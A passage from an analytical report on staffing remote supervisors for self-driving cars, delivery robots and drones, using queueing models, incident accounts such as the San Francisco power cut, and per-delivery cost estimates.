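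A car needed a supervisor only if both it and a vehicle on the motorway could reach the merge point within five seconds, even if both accelerated as hard as possible. In Los Angeles County, with 25% automated cars that did not communicate with each other, the number of supervisors depended on what they had to watch:

| What supervisors watch | Busiest moment | Average over the day |
|---|---|---|
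| Every automated car for its whole motorway trip | 5,067 | 2,653 |
| Every merge | 38 | 10 |
| Only merges where a collision is possible | 32 | 8 |

At the busiest moment, one supervisor was enough for about 158 cars. In every county and at every share of automated cars, more than 99% fewer supervisors were needed than with one person per car. Nearly all of this reduction came from watching merges instead of whole trips. Leaving out the merges where no collision was possible reduced the number of supervisors in Los Angeles by only six more.

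When cars shared their plans and changed lanes to make room, the requirement fell further, by up to 43%, and average speeds dropped by at most about 3%. Delivery robots have no close equivalent because they can't ask ordinary drivers to make room, though they can avoid the most difficult crossings.

The result depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that the cars needed help only at merges and that a supervisor could go straight from one merge to the next. The five-second limit came mainly from studies of how quickly people take over a car's controls, whereas a remote supervisor has to understand an unfamiliar scene on a screen. If a merge took ten seconds and the supervisor needed another 20 beforehand to understand the scene, the work would triple. The count was also calculated with hindsight from a single day's traffic, so a company would need more people to cover an unexpected peak.

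The same principle applies to sidewalk robots, whose road crossings are like merges, but it saves less supervision because robots spend much more of their time crossing roads than cars spend merging. In Los Angeles, merges took up about 0.4% of the cars' time on the motorway. Four 30-second crossings take up 8% of a robot's 25-minute trip, so if 100 robots were all on trips, an average of eight would be crossing at any moment. The Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of about one second if 12 supervisors watch every crossing. That is a ratio of about 8:1, not counting the work of answering requests for help.

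Even that ratio is possible only where there are few crossings. Starship's robots average 20 crossings and 2.2 km per delivery. If a supervisor spent 30 seconds on each crossing, that would take ten minutes of a trip that lasts about 22 minutes at 6 km/h, so one person could oversee about two robots. A company with that many crossings can reach a high ratio only if its software handles most of them without a supervisor.

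### Tasks that cannot wait

A robot can wait at the kerb for a supervisor, but a car that is already merging cannot. Erlang C does not apply to the car, because it assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone answers. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, use a different formula for such cases. With $N$ supervisors and a load of $A$, the share of tasks that find everyone busy and go unsupervised is

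$$P = \frac{A^N/N!}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N} A^k/k!}$$

If the 100 robots in the crossing example could not wait at the kerb, 12 supervisors would leave about one crossing in 20 unwatched. Reducing that to fewer than one in 1,000 would take 18 supervisors. Robots that can wait a few seconds in a safe place therefore need a third fewer supervisors.

The company can also prevent the tasks from coinciding. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) plans a fleet's routes so that the vehicles needing remote control never outnumber the people available in any time interval. A robot might leave the shop half a minute later, for example. This works for crossings, which the company can predict, but not for an unexpected parked van.

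Most urgent problems during a drone's flight cannot wait for a supervisor, but the software handles them, so the number of drones per supervisor depends little on any queue. Neither fan-out nor Erlang C gives a meaningful limit for pilots like Wing's in routine operation.

### Where the formulas fail

The Erlang C example assumes that most cases are short and a few are somewhat longer, but handling times for real robots may vary more. Suppose one supervisor has 20 robots, and 95% of requests take 30 seconds while the other 5% take ten and a half minutes. The average handling time is still one minute, but the mean wait rises from 120 seconds to 345 because several robots can queue behind one long case. If every request took exactly one minute, the mean wait would be only 60 seconds. A company therefore needs to record the full range of its handling times, and should pass long cases to a separate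 person or to field workers.

The formulas also assume that each supervisor deals with one request at a time. But *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote help for automated vehicles at road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel within certain limits, and that they were more satisfied with two than with one. This is plausible for remote advice, where a supervisor can set a waypoint for one robot and turn to another while the first one moves. The formulas would then overestimate the staff needed. The assumption still holds for remote steering, because nobody can safely steer two robots at once.

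Duties other than answering requests reduce the number of vehicles per supervisor. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person cannot help a vehicle and keep an overview of the whole fleet at the same time, because each requires close attention. It assigns the two jobs to different people, although one person may switch between them in a small fleet. In the example with 100 robots, a company that wants five people answering requests would need a sixth to watch the fleet.

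Fatigue increases this number. The formulas assume a supervisor works equally fast in the first and last hours of a shift, and the merge study leaves out breaks. If each of the six people takes a ten-minute break every hour, the company needs a little over seven on the shift to keep six at their screens. The ratio then falls from 20:1 to about 14:1. If tired supervisors also take 75 seconds per request instead of 60, the load rises from 3.33 to 4.17, and the mean wait with five people answering rises from 12 seconds to about 56.

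All these calculations also assume that vehicles need help independently of each other. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) instead models remote support for driverless taxis whose requests arrive in groups.

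## What happens when many vehicles need help at once

Requests for help are easier for supervisors to handle when they are independent, because separate problems seldom coincide. If 100 robots each send two requests an hour at random, 15 or more requests arrive in the same minute about once in 420,000 minutes, or once every 16 months for a service that runs 14 hours a day. A shared cause, such as a power cut, can produce 50 requests in the same minute.

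Supervisors can do more about some of these events than others. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights, a supervisor can look at each crossing and tell the robot when to go. If the mobile network fails, no requests get through until the signal returns, and then they all arrive together. After a faulty map or software update, a robot may repeat a mistake as soon as a supervisor corrects it. During a flood or a street parade, the only useful instruction may be to stay put or go home.

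If a storm or an airspace closure affects 50 drones, each drone's software flies it home or to another landing place without waiting for a supervisor to respond, much as it does after losing its radio link. The company is then more likely to run short of landing places than of supervisors.

### Fifty robots and five supervisors

Suppose a power cut stops 50 of the 100 robots at the same moment, five supervisors are on duty and each request takes one minute. The supervisors help the first five robots immediately, the next five after a minute, and so on. If $B$ vehicles stop together and $N$ supervisors each spend a time $h$ on a request, the last vehicle waits

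$$W_{\text{last}} = \left(\left\lceil \frac{B}{N} \right\rceil - 1\right) h$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Here 50/5 is 10, so the last robot waits nine minutes before anyone attends to it. The mean wait is 4.5 minutes, compared with 12 seconds when the same team handles independent requests.

The other robots keep getting stuck for ordinary reasons. If one stops a minute after the power cut, it joins the back of the queue and waits more than eight minutes. With these extra requests, the queue takes about 18 minutes to clear.

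Each request may also take longer than one minute. Supervisors will get faster once they recognize the problem, but crowded streets and jammed junctions will slow them down. At two minutes per request, the last robot waits 18 minutes.

### A queueing model for batches

Andrew Daw, Robert Hampshire and Jamol Pender analyse this kind of queue in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*. In their model, batches arrive at random moments, and each contains about $n$ requests. There are $cn$ supervisors, so $c$ is the number of supervisors per request in a typical batch. As in the Erlang C formula, handling times vary randomly around a mean $h$, and requests wait when all supervisors are busy.

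Let $Q_n(t)$ be the number of requests that supervisors have not finished at time $t$. As batches get larger, this number divided by $n$ behaves more and more like a simpler process $\psi(t)$:

$$\frac{Q_n(t)}{n} \Rightarrow \psi(t), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\frac{\min(\psi,\, c)}{h} \;\text{ between batches}$$

Each new batch makes $\psi$ jump by the size of the batch divided by $n$. Between batches, $\psi$ falls smoothly. While it is above $c$, every supervisor is busy and the backlog shrinks at a constant rate. Below $c$, some supervisors are idle and the backlog shrinks more and more slowly. In the example with 50 robots, $n$ is 50 and $c$ is 0.1. $\psi$ jumps to 1 and falls by 0.1 a minute, so it reaches 0.1 after nine minutes, when a supervisor gets to the last robot.

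In the limit, the random differences between individual handling times average out, but the jumps remain. A company can choose $c$ so that $\psi$ exceeds it with a probability of, say, at most one in 1,000. This $c$ does not depend on $n$, so batches twice as large need exactly twice as many supervisors. Large fleets therefore lose the savings from pooling supervisors when the whole fleet stops together.

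Batches also make average workload a poor guide to waiting times. If the 100 robots' usual 200 requests an hour came in batches of 50, on average four times an hour, the five supervisors' average workload would stay the same, but the mean wait would rise from 12 seconds to about 14 minutes. Daw and his colleagues call this stress on a service "dangerous and deceptive". A batch of 50 once a week would hardly affect the supervisors' average workload, but the last robot helped would still wait nine minutes.

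The three researchers first developed the model for driverless taxis, where a single car could send a batch of requests at once. When the car met a situation it could not handle, software would simulate many ways the next few seconds might go and send each to a different person, so that an answer was ready whatever happened. They applied the model to New York taxis, assuming that each drives 70,000 miles a year and needs help once every 5,205 miles. That was the rate at which Cruise's test cars in San Francisco disengaged their automated driving in 2018. Each answer took a minute on average, and the target was for all the people answering to be busy at the same time no more than 0.1% of the time.

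With 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 required no more than one person per taxi, and batches of 100 required a fifth as many people. But batches of 500 would arrive only about every half hour, leaving about 98% of the staff idle at a typical moment, and a delivery company is unlikely to pay for so much idle time.

The model assumes that handling times within a batch are independent, which is doubtful after a power cut. If traffic blocks one junction, it probably blocks the next one too, which makes many requests slow to handle at the same time.

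### Stopping every car in Boston

Goodall considers a case in which far more vehicles would need help at once. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, authorities asked residents to stay indoors while police searched for a suspect. Goodall argues that if all cars drove themselves and many had no steering wheel, a government could enforce such a lockdown with few resources. It could jam mobile signals, mark roads as closed on the cars' digital maps or put out traffic cones that the software obeys.

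He estimates that about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed remote drivers at once, there would be almost eight vehicles for each of the 19,072 people who, by the estimate he uses, could support all driving in the United States on an ordinary day.

The shortage would be worse than this, because those 19,072 people work in shifts. If each worked 40 hours a week, about 4,500 would be on duty at a typical moment, or one for every 32 cars in Boston. At five minutes per car, the last car would wait 2 hours 40 minutes, even if every supervisor on duty in the country helped only Boston's cars. Driving each car home remotely would take much longer.

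However, extra staff might not help in a lockdown. Jamming would cut the connection between supervisors and cars, and Goodall notes that supervisors or their employers might refuse to override a government order. The scenario also assumes that every car must keep moving, but many could park.

### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented real case also involves driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxis' passenger service, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

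Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software sends a supervisor a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. This caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), told the cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves.

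The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute over 11 hours. Even if every crossing had needed a minute of help, an average of only 11 supervisors would have been busy. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 supervisors for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March. If most of that number were on duty in December, the average load does not explain the backlog. The requests probably came in much larger peaks or took much longer than a minute each. Waymo's accounts do not include the number of requests or the response times, which would settle the question.

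Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, or nearly two for each of the 829 cars. KQED and SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, both mistakenly describe this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside teams or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that emergency workers moved two more.

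*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. City records contain 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city thinks its count is too low because staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork.

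The power cut also overloaded Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A company that plans only for requests from its vehicles therefore underestimates the work, because the police and fire service need answers at the same time.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. But the software created the confirmation requests, so the distinction is not entirely clear. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

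The cars also blocked each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. A supervisor who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend a minute on a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for an answer.

Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Its representatives told the city that the company had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but gave no numbers.

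Mobile networks also failed in parts of San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A power cut can therefore increase the need for supervisors while cutting them off from some vehicles.

### Faults that spread through a fleet

The fleet's own systems can also stop many vehicles at once. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some were on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune (2026), while The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) describes videos in which passengers' calls to the company went unanswered. More supervisors would probably have shortened the waits in San Francisco, where many cars needed only a confirmation. In Wuhan, they could have reassured passengers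 but might not have been able to move the cars.

The closest case in a delivery fleet is much smaller. On 31 August 2026, a group of Coco's robots blocked a narrow pavement in the Lincoln Park district of Chicago. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that, according to Coco, a deployment error made several robots reroute at once as they left their station for the day. Dir.bg's *Дузина роботи блокираха тротоар в Чикаго след необичаен технически проблем* reports that about a dozen robots were involved and that they were moving normally again within minutes. Coco said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat, but neither report describes them.

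With five supervisors and a minute per robot, the last of 12 robots would wait two minutes, so the formula would predict the quick recovery. But a runner had to pick her way through the group, and someone in a wheelchair might not have got past. A dozen robots can do more harm if they all stop on the same stretch of pavement than if they are spread across different streets.

### Comparing the remedies

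A company can add people, change the order in which they help, or reduce the number of vehicles that need an individual answer. The table applies each remedy to the 50 stopped robots, with invented but plausible assumptions:

| Remedy | Assumption | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five supervisors | 9 minutes |
| Reserve staff | Five more people start immediately | 4 minutes |
| Triage | The ten robots in most danger go first | 1 minute for those ten, 9 for the rest |
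| One command to a group | One supervisor takes two minutes to check and send an order that works for 40 robots | 2 minutes |
| Automatic fallback | 40 robots need no answer | 1 minute for the other ten |
| Limit per area | No more than 20 robots are in the affected area | 3 minutes |

Reserve staff are the most expensive remedy. To attend to all 50 robots within a minute, the company would need 25 supervisors, who would be busy only 13% of the time on an ordinary day. It could keep some of them on call, but anyone who took ten minutes to log in would arrive after the original five had dealt with the first batch of robots. On-call staff are more useful in a long emergency. In San Francisco, requests stayed high for nearly an hour before Waymo suspended the service, so extra staff who arrived after 15 minutes could have helped a lot.

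Triage requires almost no extra resources and protects the robots in the worst places, but it does not reduce the total work. It also works only if the software can detect that a robot is on a crossing or blocking others. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city that it was creating a system of this kind for operational problems.

A single command can help dozens of vehicles, but a mistake in it affects them all. Coco's robots got in each other's way because they changed route together. A supervisor who sent 40 robots home along the same pavement could cause a similar jam. The command should spread them over different streets or release them a few at a time, as Waymo did with its parked cars. Stopping new trips also does not clear the vehicles already on the street. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

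Automatic fallbacks are the best remedy where they are safe, because they work even when the mobile network fails and do not depend on how many supervisors are on duty. If the traffic lights lose power, a robot on the sidewalk can move to one edge and wait for them to come back on. The meal it is carrying gets cold, but no supervisor has to respond urgently. A robot already halfway across the road still has to finish crossing or reverse by itself.

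Waymo's change also reduces requests, but it is riskier because its cars now cross more dark junctions without asking a supervisor. Whether this is safer overall depends on how often supervisors' answers used to prevent a mistake, which Waymo has not reported.

Limiting the number of vehicles in an area reduces how many can need help at once because of a local event, such as a power cut or a street closure. But the company then makes fewer deliveries every day to prepare for something that may happen once a year. SFMTA asked for the less drastic measure of making companies' emergency plans grow with their fleets and service areas.

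Area limits don't protect against a faulty software update, which can stop robots in every district at once. The company can install the update on five robots first and watch them for a day. If all five fail, the five supervisors can help them all immediately.

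## How companies choose and raise the ratio

Companies usually raise the supervision ratio in stages. At first an attendant walks beside the vehicle. Later one supervisor watches or drives each vehicle remotely, then one person watches several at once, and eventually supervisors help only when a vehicle requests it. Company statements document this sequence fairly well, although not every company goes through every stage. Companies disclose much less about the evidence behind each change, so any account of what that evidence should be is mostly inference.

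### From attendants to help on request

In 2021, Baemin still used attendants in a pilot service among apartment blocks in Suwon, south of Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Oh?* reports that control-centre staff monitored the robot and an employee had to accompany it over crossings. The robot carried 10 to 12 orders in a four-hour day, so even a single attendant on duty throughout would have spent 20 to 24 minutes per order.

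Coco began in Los Angeles in 2020 with remote drivers. Its co-founder Zach Rash told Auto Futures that this let the company serve shops immediately while its growing fleet collected data to train the autopilot. Serve Robotics had reached the next stage by early 2024. Serve estimates in a company filing, reproduced by Kim and colleagues, that one supervisor can monitor up to four moving robots.

None of these accounts explains what would have persuaded the company to move on, or back. The following tests are inferences from how the vehicles fail:

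| Change | Evidence that could justify it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| From an attendant to one remote supervisor per vehicle | Attendants no longer have to stop or rescue the vehicle | A hazard outside the cameras' view, or frequent loss of signal |
| From one vehicle to several watched at once | Two vehicles rarely need the same person at the same moment | Supervisors miss events on one vehicle while helping another |
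| From continuous watching to help on request | The vehicles' alerts cover nearly every case in which a watching supervisor had to step in | Harm or a near miss without an alert, or waits longer than the vehicles can safely stand still |

A small company needs a long time to collect enough evidence to remove its attendants. To show with 95% confidence that an attendant is needed at fewer than one crossing in 1,000, it must record about 3,000 crossings at which none was needed. If each order in Suwon involved two crossings, recording 3,000 would have taken more than six months of weekdays, whereas Starship's fleet makes that many in about 35 minutes.

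Before assigning several robots to one supervisor, a company should measure how often two or more of them need attention at once. Suppose each robot needs a supervisor's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. At least two would need it at once 0.7% of the time in a group of three robots, and 8.6% of the time in a group of ten.

The most important evidence for ending continuous watching is how often supervisors step in when the vehicle has not asked for help. A company can measure this by switching on the alerts while people are still watching, then reviewing the video of every intervention made without an alert. Some of these interventions will prove unnecessary, since inexperienced supervisors tend to step in early. The others are problems that nobody would have noticed if supervisors had been waiting for alerts. A fleet that makes 100 deliveries a day would need a month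 without any of these problems to show that they occur in fewer than one in 1,000 deliveries.

Once people stop watching trips, the company also loses its best way of finding out that stopping was a mistake. It could keep some of that ability by having someone watch a random 2% of trips from start to finish, which is two trips a day for a fleet that makes 100 daily deliveries.

A company can go back to continuous watching in a new district, during the first snow or after a major software update, and keep the higher ratio for the rest of the fleet. In its report on driverless cars, the Office of Senator Markey argues that a car with no safety driver needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. By the same reasoning, remote supervisors need to meet stricter standards once a robot has no attendant, because their connection and response time then matter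 more.

### Baemin: from two or three robots to more than 20

Baemin's service in the Nonhyeon-dong district of Seoul is the best-documented case of a delivery fleet raising its ratio of robots to supervisors. It started in February 2025 with four robots, and Segye Ilbo reports that they have travelled without attendants since then. At first, each supervisor had to watch two or three robots continuously. By April 2026 one person could oversee more than ten, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). In December the figure was more than 20, and interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

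However, Baemin's whole fleet is only a little over 20 robots. At the latest ratio, one person can oversee all of them, so the company has not had the chance to show whether the same person could manage 30. Baemin has probably gone from two supervisors on duty to one while its fleet grew fivefold. It still needs at least one, so the ratio can rise further only if Baemin adds robots.

Most of the increase probably came from the decision to stop watching every robot. At launch, the robots drove only 56 km a month by themselves, enough for about 25 deliveries of Starship's average length. Even if people drove them another 56 km, the supervisors had fewer than two deliveries a day to look after, and they were busy because they had to watch every robot. Since then, the total number of interventions has probably grown about twelvefold, yet fewer people seem to handle them. Better driving also mattered,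 because without it the company could not safely have stopped watching.

The Korea Times quotes Kim Byung-oh, who heads the robotics laboratory at Baemin's parent company, as saying that it "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system". For example, robots collect data on building work and road conditions during their daily deliveries, and software uses the data to update the navigation map. If 15 trips a day passed a closed pavement and each robot needed three minutes of help there, supervisors would spend 45 minutes a day on the same obstacle. With an updated map, they might have to deal with it only once. This works especially well for Baemin because all its robots use the streets around one store. In a fleet spread thinly over a large city, the next robot might not pass the obstacle for days.

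Baemin also added a rear camera to the model it introduced in August 2026, which covers a blind spot directly behind its earlier robots, according to 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. Kim said the blind spot had caused no major problems because the robots mostly drive forwards. The camera still seems sensible for a robot that nobody is watching, because the woman whom a Starship robot knocked down in Arizona was behind the robot.

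There is much less published evidence on safety. In January 2026, Baemin said that its robots had not yet caused an accident, although a passing vehicle had hit one (김, 2026, *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 그보다 더 어려운 ‘사회적 문턱’ 넘기*). That was before the ratio passed 20:1. Even if the robots had caused no accidents in all 40,000 km they have driven, the true rate could still be one accident per 13,000 km, or about one every two months at the current rate of driving. None of these reports includes how many times supervisors stepped in without an alert or how long robots waited for help.

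Kim expects robot delivery to become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots across South Korea. At 20:1, that fleet would need 100 to 150 supervisors on duty, compared with roughly 800 to 1,200 at the original ratio. But 20:1 may not hold, because the robots would work in unfamiliar districts. Baemin also plans to send them into apartment buildings from 2027, where they will have to deal with entrance doors and lifts.

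### What other companies disclose

Baemin's figure is unusual because it describes a delivery fleet in daily operation. The most relevant figures from other companies measure different things:

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | Up to 4 robots per supervisor | An estimate of the maximum, from early 2024 |
| Coco | One job per 10 robots | An estimate that includes charging, repairs and field support |
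| Starship | 99% of road crossings without intervention | How often robots need help at crossings |
| Wing | An average of 76 drones in flight per pilot | A simulation in which no drone needed individual help |
| Zipline | Two remote centres for all American flights | Where supervisors work |
| Waymo | About 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars | Remote staff for a whole driverless taxi fleet |

Serve's figure is probably out of date, because the company then had about 100 robots and has since replaced much of its navigation software.

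A Coco executive says he wants one person to manage several robots at a time, in an interview quoted in Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*. But the company objects to doing this too early. Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery* quotes it as saying the system is "not usable" if one of ten robots stalls and the other robots' orders arrive five minutes late as a result. This is a good reason to judge a ratio by its effect on the other deliveries as well as on the stuck robot.

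Coco estimates one job per ten robots. By a rough calculation, supervising ten robots at 20:1 for 12 hours every day would take 42 hours a week, which is already a full-time job and leaves nobody to charge or repair them. Coco must therefore expect a higher ratio or fewer hours in service, unless the estimate leaves out some of its remote staff.

Starship's figures suggest that help at crossings does not determine its staffing. People intervene at about 1,250 crossings a day across a fleet of more than 3,000 robots. At three minutes each, this is about 63 hours of work, enough to keep five people busy over a 12-hour day. The company almost certainly needs more than five supervisors, because robots also get stuck on pavements and requests come in peaks.

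Waymo provides the best comparison from outside delivery. Its *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, as of 17 February. That is 43 cars per agent, but not all the cars are in service. The fleet drives just over 4 million miles a week. If the cars average 12 miles an hour, about 2,000 would be moving at any moment, or about 28 per agent.

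Waymo's agents can oversee this many cars partly because they advise the cars rather than drive them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special US-based response team can move a stopped car. The 70 people include this team, so somewhat fewer are available for ordinary requests.

An agent's workload depends on how often vehicles need help and for how long, as well as on the ratio. Waymo and six other companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Cruise's cars in San Francisco had one intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. If each intervention took a minute, 9 to 18 cars travelling at 12 miles an hour would have kept one person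 busy 70% of the time.

Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability* quotes Coco as saying that every autonomous vehicle company "has somebody watching". When one person oversees 20 or more vehicles, "watching" can mean only that somebody is on duty and can see the vehicles' status.

### The supervision cost of a delivery

A higher ratio saves money because one supervisor's wage covers more deliveries. If $w$ is the hourly wage, $R$ the supervision ratio and $d$ the number of deliveries each robot makes per hour in service, then

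$$\text{supervision cost per delivery} = \frac{w}{R\,d}$$

Kim and colleagues list $24 as the median hourly wage of a robot operator in the United States. They assume 25 deliveries per robot per day, or about two an hour over a 12-hour day. They describe this as reported output, but the Serve filing they cite gives 20 to 30 a day as the most a robot could achieve.

Real fleets seem to make far fewer. Baemin's robots drive about 0.84 km per hour in service. If each order takes 2.2 km of driving, as at Starship, that is about 0.4 deliveries an hour. Starship's own figures for daily crossings and crossings per delivery imply about 6,250 deliveries a day, or roughly two for each robot in its fleet. The cost of supervision, in dollars per delivery, is therefore very different for a fully used fleet and for one with Baemin's estimated rate:

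| Supervision ratio | 2 deliveries per robot-hour | 0.4 deliveries per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 12.00 | 60.00 |
| 5:1 | 2.40 | 12.00 |
| 20:1 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 50:1 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

Raising the ratio from 1:1 to 5:1 removes 80% of the original supervision cost. Raising it to 20:1 removes another 15%, and 50:1 only 3% more. In a fully used fleet, supervision at 20:1 costs 60 cents per delivery, so eliminating it would save no more than that.

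At Baemin's estimated rate and the American wage, going from 20:1 to 50:1 still saves $1.80 per delivery. But doubling deliveries per robot at 20:1 would save $1.50 and also spread the cost of each robot over twice as many orders. A company with idle robots should therefore look for more orders before it cuts supervisors, provided the supervisors can handle the extra requests.

If a company adds robots that mostly wait for orders, the ratio rises but each supervisor still covers the same number of deliveries. Deliveries per supervisor-hour are therefore a better measure of savings. Waymo's figures work out to about 34 rides per agent-hour, or 71 cents in wages per ride at $24 an hour, though its actual wages may differ. Baemin's figures work out to about eight deliveries per supervisor-hour.

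The time supervisors spend on requests sets a lower limit on this cost. If robots need one three-minute intervention for every five deliveries, supervisors spend an average of 36 seconds per delivery. A supervisor who is busy 70% of the time can then cover 70 deliveries an hour, at 34 cents each. A fleet whose robots each make two deliveries an hour would reach this limit at 35 robots per supervisor, while one whose robots average 0.4 deliveries an hour would reach it at 175. Beyond that point, only fewer or shorter interventions can reduce the cost.

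#### When a higher ratio costs more than it saves

Raising the ratio from 20:1 to 50:1 saves 36 cents per delivery in the fully used fleet. Kim and colleagues put the average value of a food order at $35.42, including the delivery fee. If longer waits for help led to a full refund on one more order in 98, the refunds would cancel the saving.

A much smaller rise in injuries would cancel the saving. The researchers use American road-safety data to value a minor injury to a pedestrian at $8,487 and a serious one at $261,200. At those values, one additional minor injury in about 24,000 deliveries, or one additional serious injury in about 730,000, would be enough. No single company could detect such a small change within a few months.

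A smaller increase in the ratio can also save too little to justify the longer waits. In the earlier queueing example with 100 robots, reducing the team from five supervisors to four saves 12 cents per delivery at full use but raises the mean wait from 12 seconds to nearly a minute.

#### Other costs

Supervision is only one of the costs of a delivery. The prices that Kim and colleagues collected make a rough comparison possible, in dollars per delivery. It assumes an $8,000 robot that lasts two years, yearly repairs at 15% of its price and one refund per 1,000 orders. One delivery in 500 needs an hour of a field worker's time:

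| Cost | 2 deliveries per robot-hour | 0.4 deliveries per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.46 | 2.28 |
| Repairs | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Refunds | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Rescue by a field worker | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Supervision at 20:1 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Total | 1.29 | 6.05 |

The total leaves out the depot, daily charging and cleaning, insurance and software, but it still shows how ambitious Serve's target is. In 2024 Serve's head of communications told Sherwood News, for *A day in the life of an Nvidia-backed food-delivery robot*, that the company wanted to cut the cost of a delivery to $1, and that this was impossible unless people could supervise many robots at a time. At these prices, Serve would need a ratio of about 37:1 and two deliveries per robot-hour. At 0.4 deliveries per robot-hour, it would miss the target even with no supervisors, because the robot alone would cost more than $2 per delivery.

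*CostNav*, a simulation study by Kim and colleagues, gives much higher costs. Its most successful navigation method cost $30.85 per run to operate and earned $2.44. Estimated pedestrian injury costs made up nearly half of the operating cost. Repairs added $6.58, because the simulated robot needed physical help on 20% of its runs, about 100 times the rate Serve reported in January 2024. These costs are therefore a warning about how that software performed in that simulation rather than an estimate for a working fleet.

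The study also leaves supervisors' wages out of its operating costs, although it lists the wage and Serve's 4:1 ratio among its inputs. At 25 deliveries in a 12-hour day, these wages would add $2.88 per delivery, most of the $3.49 fee that the study assumes. The study says that 80% of deliveries need remote assistance, which is a misreading of the filing, where Serve estimated that its robots could navigate over 80% of their surroundings without help.

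Coco says it already makes money on its deliveries. Sacra's *Coco* quotes the company as saying that "the fundamental unit economics are working", but gives no cost per delivery. When Coco still had one driver per robot, wages alone would have cost $12 per delivery if drivers earned $24 an hour and each robot made two deliveries an hour. Coco could have reduced this by paying drivers less or sharing them between robots.

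### Work outside the control room

The supervision ratio and the cost table above leave out people who make deliveries possible but don't work at a screen. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes this work in two districts of Seoul. Cheon and Shin walked beside robots and interviewed field staff and people at 15 participating businesses. They do not name the robot companies.

Field attendants quietly followed the robots, which seemed to travel alone. The attendants wore casual clothes and face masks to blend in with the crowd, and carried phones and controllers to change a robot's route or speed. When a customer came to collect an order, the attendants hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer had trouble. In the morning, they set up the robots and drove them manually to their waiting places.

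If one remote supervisor oversees 20 robots and an attendant follows each robot, the supervision ratio is 20:1 but the company needs 21 people. Cheon and Shin do not report how many trips had an attendant. A building manager told them that he recognized a "test day" when he saw a young man following a robot, so some trips probably had no attendant.

Attendants can be a sensible precaution during a trial, but hiding them misleads the public and the city, who then judge the robots without knowing that someone was ready to step in. A company that reports its supervision ratio should also report how many trips had an attendant.

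The robots gave shop staff extra work too. Staff had to carry each order out to a robot and load it, whereas a courier comes in and collects it. They also had to enter preparation times, split large orders between several robots and check an app separate from their till. If they opened the robot's lid too late, the app kept beeping and somebody telephoned them. Some of this replaces time they would have spent with a courier, so only the difference is an additional cost. If that difference is two minutes and the worker earns $18 an hour, it costs the shop 60 cents per order, as much as supervision costs at 20:1 in the fully used fleet.

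Some shops stopped accepting robot orders at busy times. This reduces deliveries per robot when demand is highest, so leaving work to shops can raise a company's supervision cost per delivery.

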